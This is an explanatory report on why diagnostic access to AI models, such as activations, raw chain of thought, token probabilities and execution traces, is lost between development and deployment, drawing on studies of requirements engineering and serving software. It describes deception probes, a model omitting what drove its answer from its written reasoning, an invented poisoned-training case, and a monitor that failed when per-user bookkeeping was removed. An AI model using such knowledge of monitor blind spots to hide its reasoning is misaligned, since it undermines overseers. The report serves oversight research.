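# Why internal diagnostic access to AI models is lost at deployment and how to keep it

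## What internal diagnostic access is and who holds it

Internal diagnostic access is the ability to inspect how an AI model produced an output. It covers the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, the reasoning text it generates first, the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and the records of the run. The provider, the company that develops the model, can examine all of this while building and testing it. Once the model is on sale, customers, auditors and the public usually get far less, and the provider may stop recording some of this information.

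One wrong answer shows how unevenly people hold this access. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave voter registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the US broadcaster NPR. Four people might want to know whether the mistake came from an outdated web page, old training data, a misreading of a correct page, or the software around the model.

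- **The user** sees the answer, any links that came with it and perhaps a short account of the model's reasoning. A look at the state's own website would show that the date is wrong, but not why.
- **An outside evaluator**, a person or body independent of the provider that tests the model, can ask many questions and count the errors. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned such a test, which collected 151,872 answers and about 1.57 million citations from seven AI products. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. The citations hint at a cause. They do not show what a model did with the page it cited.
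- **A deployer** is an organisation that runs the provider's model inside its own product, say a newspaper with a voter helpline. It can look up the instructions it wrote for the model, the pages its search tool fetched and the order of events. If the fetched page had the right date, the newspaper can rule out a stale page.
- **The provider's engineer** can run the question again on the same version of the model, read the full reasoning text, see how close the model came to giving another date, and measure what happened inside it. The engineer can also check the product around the model: Anthropic, for instance, shows election banners to people who ask Claude about voting, and a test that bypasses the app may miss them.

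*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates a similar split with an invented incident in which an AI assistant at a financial advice firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm compares its logs, prompts and stored documents and finds that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. The regulator can show that the harmful behaviour is systematic but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or its inputs, and it later learns that the provider has already updated the model. No such investigation took place, so the confidence grades are the researchers' own judgement, but the reasons behind them also apply to real systems.

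### From a question to an answer

Software splits a language model's input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from different positions in the text and recalculates the lists using weights, which are numbers fixed by training. The numbers that the layers compute for a given input are its activations. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input and exist only briefly in the chip's memory.

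After the last layer the model produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, then

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that, at the point where the Michigan answer names a month, only "October" and "November" have a real chance, with scores of 5 and 4. Their probabilities are then about 0.73 and 0.27. Programs usually report these token probabilities as natural logarithms, or logprobs, here −0.31 and −1.31. The software picks one token, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The user reads "October". An engineer with the token probabilities can see that the model would have written "November" about one time in four. (The 0.73 is a probability that the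 model writes the word, which is a different thing from the probability that the date is right.)

Many current models work through a problem in a long stretch of text before they answer. The full text is called the raw chain of thought. The model generates it with the same token-by-token loop that produces the answer, and it becomes part of the input for the answer. A provider may instead show users a reasoning summary, which is a shortened or rewritten version.

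The model is usually connected to other software that runs searches, opens files or executes code at the model's request and returns the results. The execution trace is the ordered record of the prompts, tool calls, results and errors.

### What a probe does

Nobody can make sense of raw activations by eye, because a large model computes thousands of them for each token at each layer. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as deception or a harmful request. A researcher runs the model on many inputs whose labels say whether the property is present, saves the activations from one layer, and fits a simple formula to them. A common choice is logistic regression:

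P(property present) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

**h** is the list of activations, **w** and *b* are the numbers the probe learns, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Once trained, the probe can score new inputs with very little computation, as long as someone can supply their activations.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights wrote 200 analyses of possible security flaws in computer code, and the researchers ran its reasoning back through it. They averaged the activations over the first 256 tokens and trained probes to detect whether the reasoning contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But classifiers that saw only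 the reasoning text did about as well, so the result shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, the researchers flattened the activations along the direction the probe had found, during the run. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random directions, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051). This kind of experiment requires changing the activations while the model is running, which a researcher with only a saved copy of them cannot do.

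### Tiers of access

The same paper sorts what an overseer can see into four tiers, by how close each one is to the model's computation:

1. **Internal computation**: activations and the paths along which one part of the network influences another.
2. **Raw reasoning trace**: the chain of thought exactly as the model generated it.
3. **Processed reasoning trace**: a summary, or a filtered or compressed version, that the provider releases in its place.
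4. **User-facing explanation**: the account of the answer that appears in an interface or a report.

Each step down the list can remove something an overseer needs, or add something false. A summary may cut hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and so make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. In the Michigan case, the raw text might show the model hesitating between two dates and settling on one without checking. The summary might contain only "looked up the registration deadline", and the user-facing explanation might be a confident sentence with a link. This part of the scheme is plausible but untested by Li and colleagues, who ran experiments only on the first two tiers and left the losses further down to future work. The raw text may also give an inaccurate picture, since a model can leave out of its written reasoning what actually drove its answer.

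Token probabilities and execution traces do not fit into any of the four tiers. The probabilities come out of the last layer, before the software has chosen a token, so they fall between internal computation and the raw reasoning. Execution traces record what went into the model and what other software did with the result, so a deployer can have a complete trace of a run without any activations. A researcher with the weights can compute any activation but has no record of what a particular customer typed.

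An older, coarser vocabulary is also widely used. Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access covers its internals: the weights, the activations, and the gradients, which measure how much a small change in one internal number would change the result. "Grey-box" access falls between the two, but the term has no settled meaning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for token probabilities and a limited view of activations, but classes the raw chain of thought as black-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classes the chain of thought as grey-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term for the deployer's position, with logs and tool records but nothing from inside the model. An auditor who has been promised "grey-box access" should therefore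 ask for a list of what it includes.

### Who holds what, before and after release

Most commercial models are closed. The provider keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Other providers publish the weights for anyone to download. Who has diagnostic access differs greatly between the two kinds of release.

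| Type of access | Before release, either kind of model | After release, closed model sold through an API | After release, downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations and gradients | Provider. Outside evaluators only by special agreement. | Provider, if it records the run or repeats it. Deployers, evaluators and users: none by default. | Anyone who runs the weights with suitable software. Users of somebody else's copy: none. |
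| Token probabilities | Provider. Outside evaluators if the provider agrees. | Provider. Others only where the API returns them. | Anyone who runs the weights. |
| Raw chain of thought | Provider. Some outside evaluators. | Provider. Others get whatever the provider chooses to show: the full text, a summary or nothing. | Anyone who runs the weights. Users if the deployer passes it on. |
| Execution trace | Provider. Evaluators for their own test runs. | Divided: the provider can log requests to its servers, the deployer its own prompts, documents and tool calls. | Deployer, if it keeps logs. The original provider has none. |
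| Final output | Provider and invited testers. | Everyone who uses the model, each for their own requests. | Everyone who uses the model, each for their own requests. |

Outside evaluators have little access even in the first column. Charnock and colleagues found that they often get only black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought, and have days rather than weeks to work. Two of them, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Brundage and colleagues report that providers who grant more access typically do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. After release, an evaluator without such a contract has much the same access as any paying customer. Safety filters can hide what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests can leave the evaluator with too few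 answers for a statistically sound result.

When a model's weights are downloadable, anyone who has them can recompute its activations later. If the deployer kept the exact prompt and settings, an investigator can rerun a failed request and examine the activations. The rerun may not match the original, because the software picks tokens partly at random and the documents or tools the model used may have changed. The weights also do not come with the training data, which usually stays with the developer and is often the best evidence of where a fault came from.

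### Three ways of losing access

Some access is missing because nobody required it. A system records a run only if someone decided beforehand that it should. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the main obstacle with the logs of a running model is often that they don't exist, and seldom that they are hard to obtain. The complete text that the model received, including hidden instructions and fetched documents, also usually disappears with the request unless someone saves it. A team may leave such records out of its specification simply because it never discussed them.

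Other access disappears for engineering reasons. Activations occupy scarce memory on expensive chips, and the software that serves many users at once overwrites them within a request or between requests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovering activations after an incident "largely aspirational" with current tools, so someone has to add recording code in advance. Developers also have reasons of speed and cost to discard reasoning text. In March 2026 Anthropic changed its programming tool, Claude Code, to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so that they would resume faster and use less computation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how a bug made the tool discard earlier reasoning at every later turn as well, leaving the model with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The model lost its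 own working material, though the company may well have had other copies.

Finally, a provider may have the material and withhold it. The main examples are raw reasoning text, token probabilities and the weights. One motive is commercial secrecy. Charnock and colleagues point out that an outsider can work out parts of a model's architecture from the token probabilities it returns.

The cause matters because the remedies differ. A written requirement can lead to a log that nobody had thought to keep, but it can't make storing every activation affordable, and better storage doesn't help an auditor if the provider refuses access. More than one cause can also apply at once. Even if a provider paid to keep its activations, a deployer would still need its permission to see them. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, one result is that the evidence closest to the event disappears first unless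 someone was already recording it, while the durable evidence, such as weights and training data, is mostly held by the provider, out of reach of the people who first notice the harm.

### When the provider is also the user

An AI system can be deployed externally, to customers or the public, or internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. An internally deployed system does real work, such as writing the company's code or helping to run its experiments, and is no longer only being tested.

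A provider that uses its own model usually keeps more diagnostic access than any customer has. Staff who run into a problem work at the company that holds the weights and the raw reasoning, and they may be able to change the model's standing instructions and try again. Outsiders, however, can learn less about internal use than about a public product. A public product generates complaints, press coverage and independent tests. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use produces no such signals and that regulators cannot determine for themselves which systems a company is running.

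Access to the internal version is also a poor substitute for access to the public one when the two differ. Users of Claude Code saw only the finished product's behaviour, and Fortune (2026) quoted a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD who called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". At first Anthropic could not reproduce the faults in its own daily use or its tests. An experiment running only on its internal servers made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to the display suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It credited users who sent specific, reproducible examples, and promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build.

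## Which quality requirements survive from stakeholder need to running software

Engineers distinguish what a system does from how well, or in what manner, it does it. "The helpline answers questions about registration deadlines" describes a function, while "Staff can find out within a day why the helpline gave a particular answer" is a quality requirement, which many engineers call a "non-functional requirement". Diagnostic access depends on quality requirements like this one.

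The specification chain is the series of steps that turns a need into part of a running system. Somebody states the need, somebody writes it down as a requirement, and a team designs, codes, tests and releases the software. Suppose an editor at the newspaper with the voter helpline says the paper must be able to explain wrong answers. The written requirement has to be specific, such as keeping every fetched page and every full prompt for 90 days. The designers have to set aside storage for these records, and the programmers have to add instrumentation, which is code that records or measures the system's workings. Somebody has to write a test that fails when the record is missing, and somebody has to leave the recording on after launch despite the cost of storage. If one step fails, the newspaper probably won't notice until the first complaint about a wrong date.

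Researchers have looked for losses at most of these steps in ordinary software. Each study covers one or two steps on its own set of projects, and the quality of the evidence varies a lot.

### From a need to a document

The largest set of figures comes from NaPiRE (Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering), a recurring international survey of people who work on software. In *Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation*, Robiolo, Scott and colleagues (2019) analysed 398 responses from the 2018 round, which reached 42 countries. Respondents chose from a list of eight the qualities that were particularly important to their current project. In a separate question, they named the qualities that their requirements documents explicitly covered.

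Putting the two answers together shows how often an important quality reached paper. If I_D is the number of respondents who called a quality important and documented it, and I_ND the number who called it important and did not document it, then

documented share = I_D / (I_D + I_ND)

Of the 228 respondents who called maintainability important, 105 (46%) documented it. The table gives this percentage for all eight qualities. Its last column shows how many respondents documented a quality they had *not* called important.

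| Quality | Called it important | Of these, documented it | Of the others, documented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 255 | 62% | 24% |
| Performance | 233 | 61% | 28% |
| Security | 205 | 61% | 31% |
| Compatibility | 169 | 59% | 20% |
| Reliability | 239 | 49% | 19% |
| Maintainability | 228 | 46% | 16% |
| Portability | 77 | 40% | 12% |
| Safety | 107 | 36% | 11% |

Respondents were 2 to 3.5 times as likely to document a quality if they thought it important. Even so, they documented a requirement in only 54% of the cases where they judged a quality important. Robiolo and colleagues report smaller gaps, such as 31% for maintainability, because they divide by all 398 respondents, including those who did not think the quality mattered to their project.

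The list did not include observability, which is how well people can infer a system's internal state from what it records and emits. The nearest category is maintainability, because the international standard for software quality includes ease of diagnosing faults in it. Maintainability also covers qualities that have little to do with diagnosis, such as how easily a programmer can change the code, so the 46% is only a rough guide.

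A missing document also doesn't prove that a team neglected a requirement. Robiolo and colleagues suggest that teams may leave maintainability to good coding habits, and that some rules apply to every project in a company, so nobody repeats them in each specification. That could explain why safety ranked last, since safety work often has its own standards and paperwork. The respondents also described their projects from memory, and nobody checked their documents.

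More planning was not consistently associated with fewer undocumented qualities. Averaged over the eight qualities, 27% of respondents on purely agile projects, which plan in short cycles and write little down in advance, reported an important quality that they had not documented. The figure was 19% for projects that were "rather plan-driven" and 22% for the 37 respondents whose projects were fully plan-driven.

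An unwritten requirement can survive for a while in people's memories. Werner, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Continuously Managing NFRs*, spent several days inside each of three companies with 30 to 60 employees and then interviewed 18 of their staff. One developer worked on a feature that had to finish processing within two and a half hours, but had not written this limit down. Another said that team leads remembered many such requirements and used them to decide what could be released. New developers struggled because they had no way of knowing which requirements to preserve.

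Werner and colleagues chose these firms for their mature engineering, and 92% of the participants who answered a follow-up survey thought their employer managed quality requirements well. Anyone who wants to know a company's internal commitments about diagnosis may therefore have to ask the right team lead, who may no longer work there.

### Wording that nobody can test

In *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016) read 11 specifications from five companies, for systems in finance, railways, the car industry and other fields. The companies had labelled 346 of the 1,841 requirements as non-functional or as concerning a quality. The researchers dropped 56 of these that were out of scope or too vague to understand, and split many of the rest into single statements, which gave them 530 requirements in total.

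Some of the 530 requirements are measurable. One sets a maximum number of seconds between a train passing a message and the railway system decoding it, so a tester with a stopwatch can show that the system has failed. At the other extreme, a specification for a facility management system requires "easy and efficient maintainability". No test can show that the system lacks this, so its builders can declare the requirement met whatever they deliver.

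Quality requirements do not have to be vague, however. Three quarters of the 530 described how the system should behave, and testers could have written ordinary system tests for the 51.5% that described externally visible behaviour. More than a fifth were functional requirements mislabelled as quality requirements. The label matters because companies usually leave quality requirements without numbers and test them less thoroughly than functional ones, according to earlier interview studies summarised by Eckhardt and colleagues. In one of those studies, software architects said that their projects had met most of the quality requirements by the end, although they had checked only a few kinds.

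Very few requirements concerned diagnosis. Of the 530, 24 (4.5%) concerned maintainability, compared with 104 for security, and only seven (1.3%) concerned analysability, the standard's word for how easily people can diagnose faults. Maintainability was also the only class in which the largest share of requirements dealt with the system's internals. Requirements about internals are easy to lose without anyone noticing. A normal test of the voter helpline sends a question and checks the date in the answer, so it passes even if the system hasn't kept the page it fetched. Only a test that looks for the stored page would catch the omission.

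These counts come from specifications that five companies were willing to share, and classifying the requirements took some judgement. When the researchers first sorted them independently, they agreed so rarely that they rewrote the scheme and did the final sorting together. But even if many requirements were misclassified, diagnosis would still be a tiny part of what these companies wrote down.

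Some qualities are hard to test even when a team tries. One of Werner and colleagues' interviewees said results varied so much that it was hard to set a good threshold between working and not working. Another said tests tend to cover cases where everything goes well, while real failures have causes nobody had thought of. The same difficulty applies to diagnostic records, because a team has to decide what to keep before it knows what will go wrong.

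### From the document to the code

A requirement can also remain in the documents but have no counterpart in the code. In *NFR-to-Code Traceability in a Blockchain-IoT System*, Wang, Keung and colleagues (2026) studied an industrial project that collects data from internet-connected devices and stores evidence of it on a blockchain. They divided its requirement documents into 38 statements, 11 about functions and 27 about qualities. Two senior developers independently compared the statements with the project's 22 code files, then resolved their disagreements.

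They found a file that directly carried out the requirement for nine of the 11 functions but for only nine of the 27 qualities. For another nine qualities they found a file on the right subject that fell short of the requirement, and for the last nine they found nothing. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (Fisher's exact test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.01), but the counts come from one project, so they are weak evidence of what is typical.

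One unmet requirement was that the system encrypt its communications so that nobody could intercept and alter them. The developers found the file that sets up the connection. It supplies a user name and password but does not turn on encryption. Someone who checked only that the project had a file for secure communication would have marked the requirement as met.

The method can miss requirements that the system meets. For example, the documents required simple queries to get a response within one second, and the developers found no code that enforces this, but a program can be fast enough without such code. The researchers also looked for a single file directly responsible for each requirement, whereas programmers often spread a quality such as reliability over many files or leave it to a setting in third-party software. The 33% is therefore the share of quality requirements with clear evidence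 in one file, and the system may have met a larger share.

The missing evidence is itself a problem for an outside evaluator, who could have trouble establishing whether a promised quality is there even with the full specification and all the code. Wang and colleagues tested whether four standard search methods could match requirements to code automatically. The best method, which ranks files mainly by the words they share with the requirement, scored 0.71 out of 1 for functions, 0.43 for qualities and 0.35 for security requirements. The exact values mean little because there were only nine, nine and three test cases respectively, but the order fits what the two developers found by hand.

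### When an AI agent writes the code

AI agents now write a good deal of new code, including the log statements that later diagnosis depends on, which are lines of code that write messages about what the program is doing. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) compared 4,550 pull requests (code changes proposed for review) by agents with 3,276 by people, from 81 well-established open-source projects. They detected log statements with search patterns, which were right 96% of the time in a sample they checked by hand.

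The agents' logging habits were similar to people's. In 45 of the 77 projects with any logging changes, agents touched logging in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did, and in 29 they touched it in a larger share (p = 0.019). Message length was similar, and in large changes the number of log statements per thousand lines was almost identical. People most often exceeded agents in routine messages about normal operation, which they used more in about a quarter of the projects. Such messages matter for a fault like the Michigan date, because the helpline would not have crashed or raised an error, and an error-only log would have been empty.

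The researchers then checked whether people tell agents to log at all. They could see instructions for 1,308 of the agents' pull requests, either in the task description or in a standing file of guidance for agents. Only 61 of these pull requests (4.7%) had instructions about logging. People may have given others in private chats, which the researchers could not see.

Agents often did not follow logging instructions. The headline figure, that they ignored 67% of requests, rests on just 15 pull requests whose task description mentioned logging, of which ten did not comply. Detailed instructions did no better than general ones. Compliance with the standing files looked even worse, with only three of the 36 pull requests under an instruction to add logs doing so. This second result is hard to interpret because some agents may never have received the file, and a general rule to log errors does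 not mean that every small change needs a new log statement. The remaining ten pull requests all came from one project that told agents to remove temporary debugging messages before finishing. All ten complied, possibly because the agents had never added any.

Overall, agents changed logging in 14.8% of the pull requests with a logging instruction and in 20.8% of those without one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.25). The compliance rates are probably out of date, because much stronger models have replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which Ouatiti and colleagues give as examples of the models behind the agents. But better models do not help when nobody gives a logging instruction, and the researchers expect people's habit of omitting one to last longer than the agents' failure to follow it.

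The logging figures do not show that agents created extra repair work, although Ouatiti and colleagues describe people as "silent janitors" who clean up after the agents. People made 72.5% of the later changes to log statements in the agents' pull requests and 99.5% in human pull requests. Among pull requests that introduced logging changes, people revised the logging in 77% of the agents' and 82% of the human ones.

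Reviewers hardly ever discuss logging. About 2.2% of the pull requests studied received a review comment on it, whether an agent or a person had written the code, and automated tools wrote most of those comments. Whoever fixes a log usually does so without writing down a rule, so the next author, human or not, has no more guidance than the last.

### Monitoring built after the failure

Operators find out whether they can diagnose a system once it is running. For *On Observability and Monitoring of Distributed Systems*, Niedermaier, Koetter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 28 software professionals from 16 organisations between February and April 2019. The interviewees worked on or with systems made up of many separate services, in fields such as telecommunications, insurance and connected devices. Several interviews described a team that had released its service without working out what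 it would need to observe. When something failed in production, the team could not find the cause, or did not notice the failure until customers complained. It built monitoring only after that, usually in a hurry and for that one problem.

The interviewees gave several reasons that match the losses earlier in the chain. Often nobody had said what the service was supposed to achieve. Teams did not know which levels of availability or performance mattered, so they did not know what to measure. One interviewee said it is hard to introduce such targets late, when colleagues object that this is not what they agreed to, and "nobody actually formulated what the promise was".

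Companies also put features first because they wanted to reach the market quickly. Most of the participants said they built monitoring bit by bit, in reaction to events, because they lacked time. Werner and colleagues found much the same at three companies, where 14 of the 18 interviewees acknowledged that their company was making trade-offs with quality or had done so. A manager at one of them said "nobody's looked at this last six months" about a system that needed attention, because there was too much to do and there were too few people.

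Another problem was that each team looked after its own service, and often nobody was in charge of the view across all of them. One of Niedermaier and colleagues' interviewees said that when users complained, everyone looked for the fault separately, and it took several rounds of escalation and conference calls to agree on where it was. A record that helps the whole organisation is easy to leave out when no single team needs it for its own work. Some interviewees also said that full transparency was often unwelcome, because a good record can show afterwards who was to blame.

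Developers also know little about what diagnostic information they will lack after deployment. While building a service, they can ask the colleague who designed it, and several interviewees said that diagnosis depended more on such experts than on any monitoring. Developers did not know enough about how the services would interact under real use, so the blind spots stayed hidden until the system was running. Similarly, a provider's engineers who can read a model's reasoning and activations internally have little occasion to notice that the released product records neither.

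The interviewees also reported that they often could not see inside services bought from other companies, so they could not tell how these services affected the whole system. Werner and colleagues found that the most popular way to deal with a quality such as security or reliability was to hand it to a large cloud company. This saved a great deal of work, but the buyer could lose control over that quality. A deployer that uses a provider's model through an API gets the same benefit and takes the same risk.

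The interviews are better evidence for these mechanisms than for how common they are. Niedermaier and colleagues found their participants through personal contacts and at developer conferences, and some worked for companies that sell monitoring tools and so have an interest in promoting monitoring. The researchers do not claim that their results generalize. They also had no comparison group of teams that had specified their monitoring in advance, so the interviews cannot show how much earlier planning would have helped.

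### Machine-learning projects

A trained model is harder to understand than a program that a person wrote line by line, which might make the problem worse, but the main survey's results are mixed. In *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024) asked practitioners which quality requirements typically play a major role in machine-learning projects. They collected 188 complete responses from 25 countries between January and April 2022. Data quality came first (70%), followed by the reliability of the model (43%), the performance of the whole system (41%), the explainability of the model (38%) and usability (30%). About 11% said that their projects did not consider quality requirements.

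Explainability's place in this list tells against a simple story in which teams forget about everything except features. More than a third of the respondents treated it as a major requirement, about as many as named reliability. (The published confidence intervals are a fraction of a percentage point wide, which is far too narrow. With fewer than 200 respondents, each figure is uncertain by about seven points in either direction, so the order of reliability, performance and explainability could easily be different.)

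Explainability is different from diagnostic access, though. A bank can explain a refused loan by listing the factors that counted most, without keeping any record of how the model computed its answer. Explainability was also easier to achieve for many of these systems than it is for a large language model. About 56% of respondents used decision trees, which reach a result through a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read if the tree is small. Most projects sorted things into categories or predicted numbers, and the survey closed months before the release of ChatGPT. Customers and regulators can also see whether a company supplies an explanation, which gives it a reason to do so, but nobody outside the company can see whether it has kept the activations.

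In the same survey, project leads (56%) and data scientists (55%) did most of the work of writing requirements, and requirements engineers took part in only 11% of cases. Notebooks, which are working files that mix code, results and comments, were the most common place to document requirements, and 17% of respondents said they did not document them at all. A data scientist's notebook suits the details of an experiment, but it is a poor way to tell the team that runs the finished product what it must record.

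*ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024) covers the later stages using the same 188 responses, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. On average, respondents estimated that about 39% of the models in production had any monitoring. A third of them put the share below 20% and about a fifth put it above 80%, so practice varied widely between companies.

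Teams that monitored a model mostly did so from the outside, by tracking inputs and outputs (63%) or outputs and decisions (62%). Only 28% monitored what Zimelewicz and colleagues call interpretability output, meaning information about why the model gave its result, and 13% monitored fairness. The gap between this 28% and the 38% who called explainability a major requirement doesn't show how much of the need was lost between requirement and running software. The two figures come from separate questions with different groups of respondents, and a team can explain a model's results to customers without monitoring the explanations.

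Respondents most often complained that they had to build their own monitoring tools, did not know which measures to choose, and lacked experience. Niedermaier and colleagues' interviewees had made the last two complaints three years earlier. About 71% of respondents said their organisation did not follow MLOps practices, which automate the retraining, release and monitoring of models. Ready-made tools have improved since 2022, so the monitoring rates may well be higher today.

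Requirements can also be lost when a machine learning model changes but its written requirements don't, a problem that ordinary software has to a much smaller degree. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 people between March and June 2025 about the systems cars use to detect and track what is around them. Frequent retraining changes what such a system does, and the written requirements and safety checks fall behind. For instance, when a system that used to detect objects begins to predict where they will go, it needs limits on how far ahead it predicts and how confident it must be. The team may assume these limits without adding them to the specification, and then no test covers them.

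The same thing can happen to diagnostic tools. A probe may stop working once the provider retrains the model, even if the specification still lists it as a safeguard. Saeeda and Abraham did not study probes, and their interviews, mostly with people in the Swedish car industry, don't show how often the problem occurs. But it follows from how development works, and a provider that updates its models every few months should expect it.

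### How much carries over to AI providers

None of these studies followed access to a model's activations, reasoning text or token probabilities from stakeholder need to running software at a frontier laboratory, a company that trains the most capable models. They cover ordinary software and mostly smaller machine-learning systems, and their implications for diagnostic access depend on whose access is being considered.

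These findings apply most directly to deployers. The newspaper's helpline is ordinary software built around a model somebody else trained, and its execution traces are logs like any others. The newspaper's developers have no obvious advantage over the people in these studies in writing down what to record or checking that the code records it.

The comparison is looser for a provider. The pressures that the interviewees described, such as tight release dates and records that no single team needs, do not depend on the technology, so AI companies probably face them too. The Claude Code faults fit the pattern to some extent, since Anthropic promised better internal testing only after customers had complained. But this is a single case, and it concerns how the company tested more than what it recorded.

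But providers also differ from these companies. Many researchers at providers work on reading activations and reasoning text, so the need has informed advocates inside the company, which analysability did not seem to have in the specifications that Eckhardt and colleagues read. An extra log statement is nearly free, so a team that leaves it out has usually just not thought of it, while a provider that decides against saving every activation may have weighed the expense carefully. None of these studies deals with a company that has a record and keeps it from its customers. If a provider hides its models' reasoning for commercial reasons, a better specification process will only help it hide that reasoning more reliably.

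These percentages should not be applied to diagnostic access to AI models. Multiplying the 46% of important maintainability needs that reach a document by the 33% of quality requirements with clear evidence in the code would not give an overall survival rate, because the first figure counts survey respondents and the second counts statements from one blockchain project. A quality missing from the documents may also still be in the code because a programmer thought it sensible. Measuring survival would mean following one kind of access, such as the ability to rerun a failed request with its activations, through one provider's requirements, code, tests and release decisions. Only the provider has the documents needed to do this.

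## How serving software discards a model's internal states

A team can require access to a model's activations, build the tools for it, and still lose that access at deployment, because the research and product teams run the same weights on different software. Research software lets people easily inspect any step of the computation. Serving software has to answer many users at once at low cost, and much of its speed comes from never storing the intermediate results.

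### Copying activations in a research run

Researchers mostly use PyTorch, a programming library that represents each layer of a model as a separate object. They can record a layer's output by attaching a hook, a short function that PyTorch runs every time the layer finishes. The hook copies the output to main memory, and the model continues running. A few lines of code are enough to save one layer's activations for a set of prompts. Researchers also know which activations belong to which prompt because they sent the prompts in a fixed order.

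Even here, hooks have limits, and they were not designed for a service with thousands of users. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that a hook captures only what goes into or comes out of a component, and that PyTorch's documentation presents hooks as tools for debugging and profiling.

### What changes in production

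A chip runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels. In a research run, the computer's main processor launches them one at a time. *Foundry* (2026) explains that many kernels are so short that launching them can take up a significant share of the total time. Serving programs such as vLLM therefore record the whole series once, as a "CUDA graph", and replay it for each new token. The replay repeats the work on the chip without running any Python code, including ordinary hooks.

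The simplest fix is to turn off the CUDA graph recordings, as the sample code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) does with a single setting. How much this slows the model depends on the chip. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that CUDA graphs made a model with 7 billion weights generate text 1.26 times as fast for a single user on an H100, a fast data-centre chip, but only 1.03 times as fast on the slower L4.

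**Fused operations.** Chips can often calculate faster than they can move numbers to and from main memory. A compiler therefore merges neighbouring operations, so that each result passes straight to the next operation without being written to memory. A hook between merged operations forces the chip to write the result, rounded to the storage format, which can slightly change what the model computes. Yu and colleagues tested hooks at different points in a small Qwen model. Most left the output identical to the last bit, but hooks on two of the inputs to attention changed it slightly when each number was stored in 2 bytes.

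Fusion can also change what a layer returns. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, which many probes read. *VERS* (2026) notes that vLLM keeps the latest result and the earlier total as two separate pieces, so a hook has to add them together. The sample code mentioned above copies only the first piece whenever a layer returns several. A probe trained in ordinary research code would then receive a list of the right length with the wrong numbers, and the software would not report an error. This problem does not arise if the researcher also trains the probe on the first piece alone.

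**Attention.** In each layer, several attention heads compute how much weight each token gives to each earlier token. A head gives each pair of tokens a raw score, then turns each token's scores into weights with the same formula that turns logits into token probabilities, so every weight depends on a sum over all of that token's scores. Older software stores the full table of weights, with a row and a column for every token. Serving software mostly uses FlashAttention, which *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes step by step. FlashAttention processes the tokens in blocks, keeps a running maximum and a running sum for each row, adds each block's contribution to the output and discards the scores. By the time the sum is complete, after the last block, the earlier scores are gone. The full table never exists in memory, so no hook can copy it.

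**Batching.** A research batch has a fixed order, while a serving program rebuilds its batch at every step as some requests finish and others arrive. The program joins tokens from unrelated users into one long list and may split a long prompt over several steps, so anyone capturing activations has to record which rows belong to which request. If two prompts begin with the same text, the program may also reuse stored results for the shared part and compute no new activations for those tokens.

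Mistakes in this bookkeeping can disable a safeguard. In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to read activations in vLLM and block harmful answers. When they removed the parts that keep each user's readings separate, the system released 878 answers that it otherwise blocked, all in response to a standard set of harmful prompts.

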